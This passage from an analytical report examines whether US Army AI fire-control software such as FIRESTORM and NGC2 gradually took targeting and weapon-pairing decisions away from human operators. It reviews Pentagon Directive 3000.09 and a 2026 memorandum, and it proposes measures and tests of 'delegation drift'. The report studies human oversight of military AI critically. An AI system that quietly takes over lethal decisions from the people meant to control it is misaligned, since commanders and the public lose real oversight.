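Both Murray and Magsig appealed to Defense Department policy. The main document is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2012 version, amended in 2017, was in force during the 2020 to 2022 exercises. A new version replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

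The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

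The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy. Murray and Magsig were therefore describing a stricter rule than the department had written. If human approval at Yuma rested on the Army's own practice, the Army could loosen some of it without a change to the directive.

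The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. The everyday terms in the table are approximate equivalents from Just Security, except the last, which follows common usage.

| Type of weapon system | Who selects targets | Nearest everyday term | Special senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects each target or specific group of targets | In the loop | No |
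| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |

For weapons that need special approval, three senior officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that each attack will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that realistic testing supports the claims. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

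A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it or any such weapon had received a waiver. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

The existing rules gave the Army two ways to deal with Murray's swarm of 100 drones. One of the exceptions lets a supervised weapon select and attack objects by itself, without the special approval, if it is defending a staffed base or a crewed vehicle from an attack too fast or too large for people to handle. The directive also counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, so an operator could select the whole swarm and leave the individual shots to a semi-autonomous weapon.

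### Whether the directive covers a tool like FIRESTORM

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that only displays a recommendation on a map might fall outside it. The directive more plausibly covers FIRESTORM when it turned guns mounted on armoured trucks towards their targets, because it was then controlling part of a weapon.

If the directive did apply, FIRESTORM with a person selecting each target would count as semi-autonomous and would not have needed the special approval. That category allows software to find and identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The 2023 text also defines fielding as operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and FIRESTORM was still a laboratory project in 2021. However, the directive's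 general requirements also cover design and testing.

Those definitions concern only the choice of target, so they do not require a person to approve each weapon pairing. If an operator selected every target and software then assigned every howitzer, rocket launcher and drone without asking anyone, the arrangement could still count as semi-autonomous, even though all authority over pairing would have moved to the software. The general duty to allow human judgement over force might limit this in some cases, such as when one weapon would endanger civilians and another would not.

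The rule is stricter about targets, but its limits are unclear. Selecting a particular formation of tanks is enough, but selecting a type of tank is not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area. It is also unclear whether a commander's decision in the morning to attack every launcher in a valley would satisfy the rule, because it covers a type of target in an area rather than launchers anyone has seen.

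The directive also requires that the display show clearly which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, and that relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology. It sets no minimum time for review and does not require that the operator see alternatives. An operator who has four seconds and sees only one option might therefore meet the definition of someone who selected the target.

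Just Security identifies a related gap in the rules for AI that advises on an attack before anyone aims a weapon. If autonomy lies in a network that connects many weapons, rules about each weapon system may not cover it. FIRESTORM was an early example of such software, and NGC2 spreads the work over several applications, which makes the system's boundary harder to define.

### The revision due in September 2026

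The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The deadline therefore fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a revision, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public version.

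The memorandum barely specifies how much a person must do. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Both a supervisor who can stop a weapon and an operator who approves every shot would meet that definition. The memorandum omits the directive's phrase about human judgement over the use of force but does not repeal it.

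Under Trump's national security AI memo, commanders remain accountable for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A commander can be accountable for a pairing without having had a real chance to examine it. Accountability then gives the commander a reason to demand better information, but it does not provide that information or the time to examine it.

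### A test for delegation drift

Official wording is a poor measure of delegation drift, because the same words can describe very different arrangements. Five features of the work itself would give a better one:

- **Decisions made before a person is involved.** Authority moves towards software if it goes from labelling an object to also ranking it and choosing a weapon before anyone looks.
- **What happens if nobody acts.** A system that waits for approval gives the person more authority than one that proceeds unless someone stops it.
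- **Time to review.** Less time means weaker control, unless the person has already studied the target.
- **Information shown.** An operator who sees an image and the other available weapons can check more than one who sees a symbol.
- **Ease of refusal.** If rejecting a recommendation takes a long explanation and accepting it takes a click, people will probably accept more of them.

In the table, "documented" means that an official or a reporter described the arrangement, and "inferred" means that it follows from other evidence.

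| Measure | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions before a person is involved | Documented: software labelled the target. In one engagement an operator forwarded it before FIRESTORM recommended a weapon | Documented: in one scenario, robots recognised the enemy and worked out the best shooter | Documented: in one trial, software labelled a vehicle and generated a fire mission |
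| If nobody acts | Documented: no order went to the guns | Inferred: no shot, since Magsig said policy required a human decision-maker | Inferred: the mission waited, since Ellis said people saw the target before the decision to fire |
| Time to review | Inferred: under 20 seconds in the fastest cases | Unknown | Unknown |
| Information shown | Documented: a map, with images and video available | Documented: a shared map with some errors | Documented: drone video |
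| Ease of refusal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for weapons, though Welch said soldiers could quickly reject false targets |

The table does not show that pairing authority moved after 2020. Only the first row suggests that machines took on a larger role, and only if the operator in Washington State who passed the satellite target to Yuma in 2020 studied the image first. In that case, a person made a judgement before FIRESTORM chose a weapon, whereas in 2021 the robots identified targets and proposed shooters with nobody in between. If the operator only forwarded the message, the two arrangements were much the same.

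People appear to have had more say in pairing targets with weapons in 2025 than at Yuma, because two groups of staff shared the choice of weapon under the 4th Infantry Division's existing procedure. Nobody has published how much of that choice they still made by the summer of 2026.

On the second measure, the systems seem to have waited for human approval throughout. This could change without a new algorithm, because if a machine can already either wait for approval or act under supervision, its default depends on a setting and an instruction to the crew. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

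### The arguments for and against drift

The argument that authority drifted is strongest over a longer period than the table covers. In the older artillery process, a human observer found the target and asked for fire. By 2020 software could propose a target from a satellite image, and by 2025 it could start a fire mission from drone video. Software now does more of the work before the first human decision, and the person responds to a proposal instead of making one. That matters because automation bias is harder to resist for someone who has not formed their own view. In a British trial in 2022, an F-35 was to pass a target directly to a rocket launcher without going through a headquarters, which would have removed another point where a person might object.

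This is good evidence that software took over part of target identification and the initiative that came with it. It is much weaker evidence that FIRESTORM shifted pairing from people to software, since AFATDS was already recommending weapons.

The officials' language also seems to loosen over time, though not steadily. Coffman said in 2020 that a human "must confirm" the target, Magsig spoke of a human "on the loop" in 2022, and Ellis said in 2025 that a human still looked but that it was early days. Murray's wording, however, became stricter during 2021. In April he questioned the need for a human against drones, and in October he wrote that a person always decides. He may have been thinking of different targets, and Ellis may have meant only that the recognition software was immature.

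Every official who addressed the point said that people kept the decision to use lethal force against other people, which counts against the idea that authority drifted away from them. A person's formal approval does not prove careful review, but removing it would be a large and visible change, and none of the accounts from 2020 to 2026 describes that happening in an Army exercise.

The Army had also openly given some firing decisions to machines years before FIRESTORM. Murray pointed out that C-RAM, a gun system that protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, fires at incoming rockets and mortar shells based on a radar detection. It stops when it detects a conflict in the radar picture and resumes when the conflict clears. Asia Times credits it with more than 375 interceptions and no friendly-fire losses. FIRESTORM's approval step was therefore more restrictive than what the Army already accepted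 for defence. But C-RAM's record is limited evidence about whether software should choose targets on the ground, because a falling rocket has no crew and leaves only seconds to react.

The comparison between years is also weak because the systems differ. In 2020 the Army showed visitors a laboratory prototype. In 2021 the robots were scouting, and in 2025 the software was looking for one old vehicle on a familiar range. Differences in the human role could come from the task, the unit or the program, even if the Army was no more or less willing to give up authority.

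If the Pentagon revised its directive or doctrine to let AI start an attack under supervision, it would explicitly transfer authority, and Congress and the public could debate the change. A gradual shift would be harder to see, because the rules would still require a person to decide even as that person had less time and information and refused less often.

The Army could look for it by giving crews the same test each year. At Capstone 6, for instance, the simulated messages could have included a few deliberate errors, such as a wreck still listed as a live launcher or a howitzer assigned to a target beyond its range. The Army could then have counted how many of these errors the crews rejected and how many sound recommendations they refused, and repeated the count at later exercises even after the software had changed.
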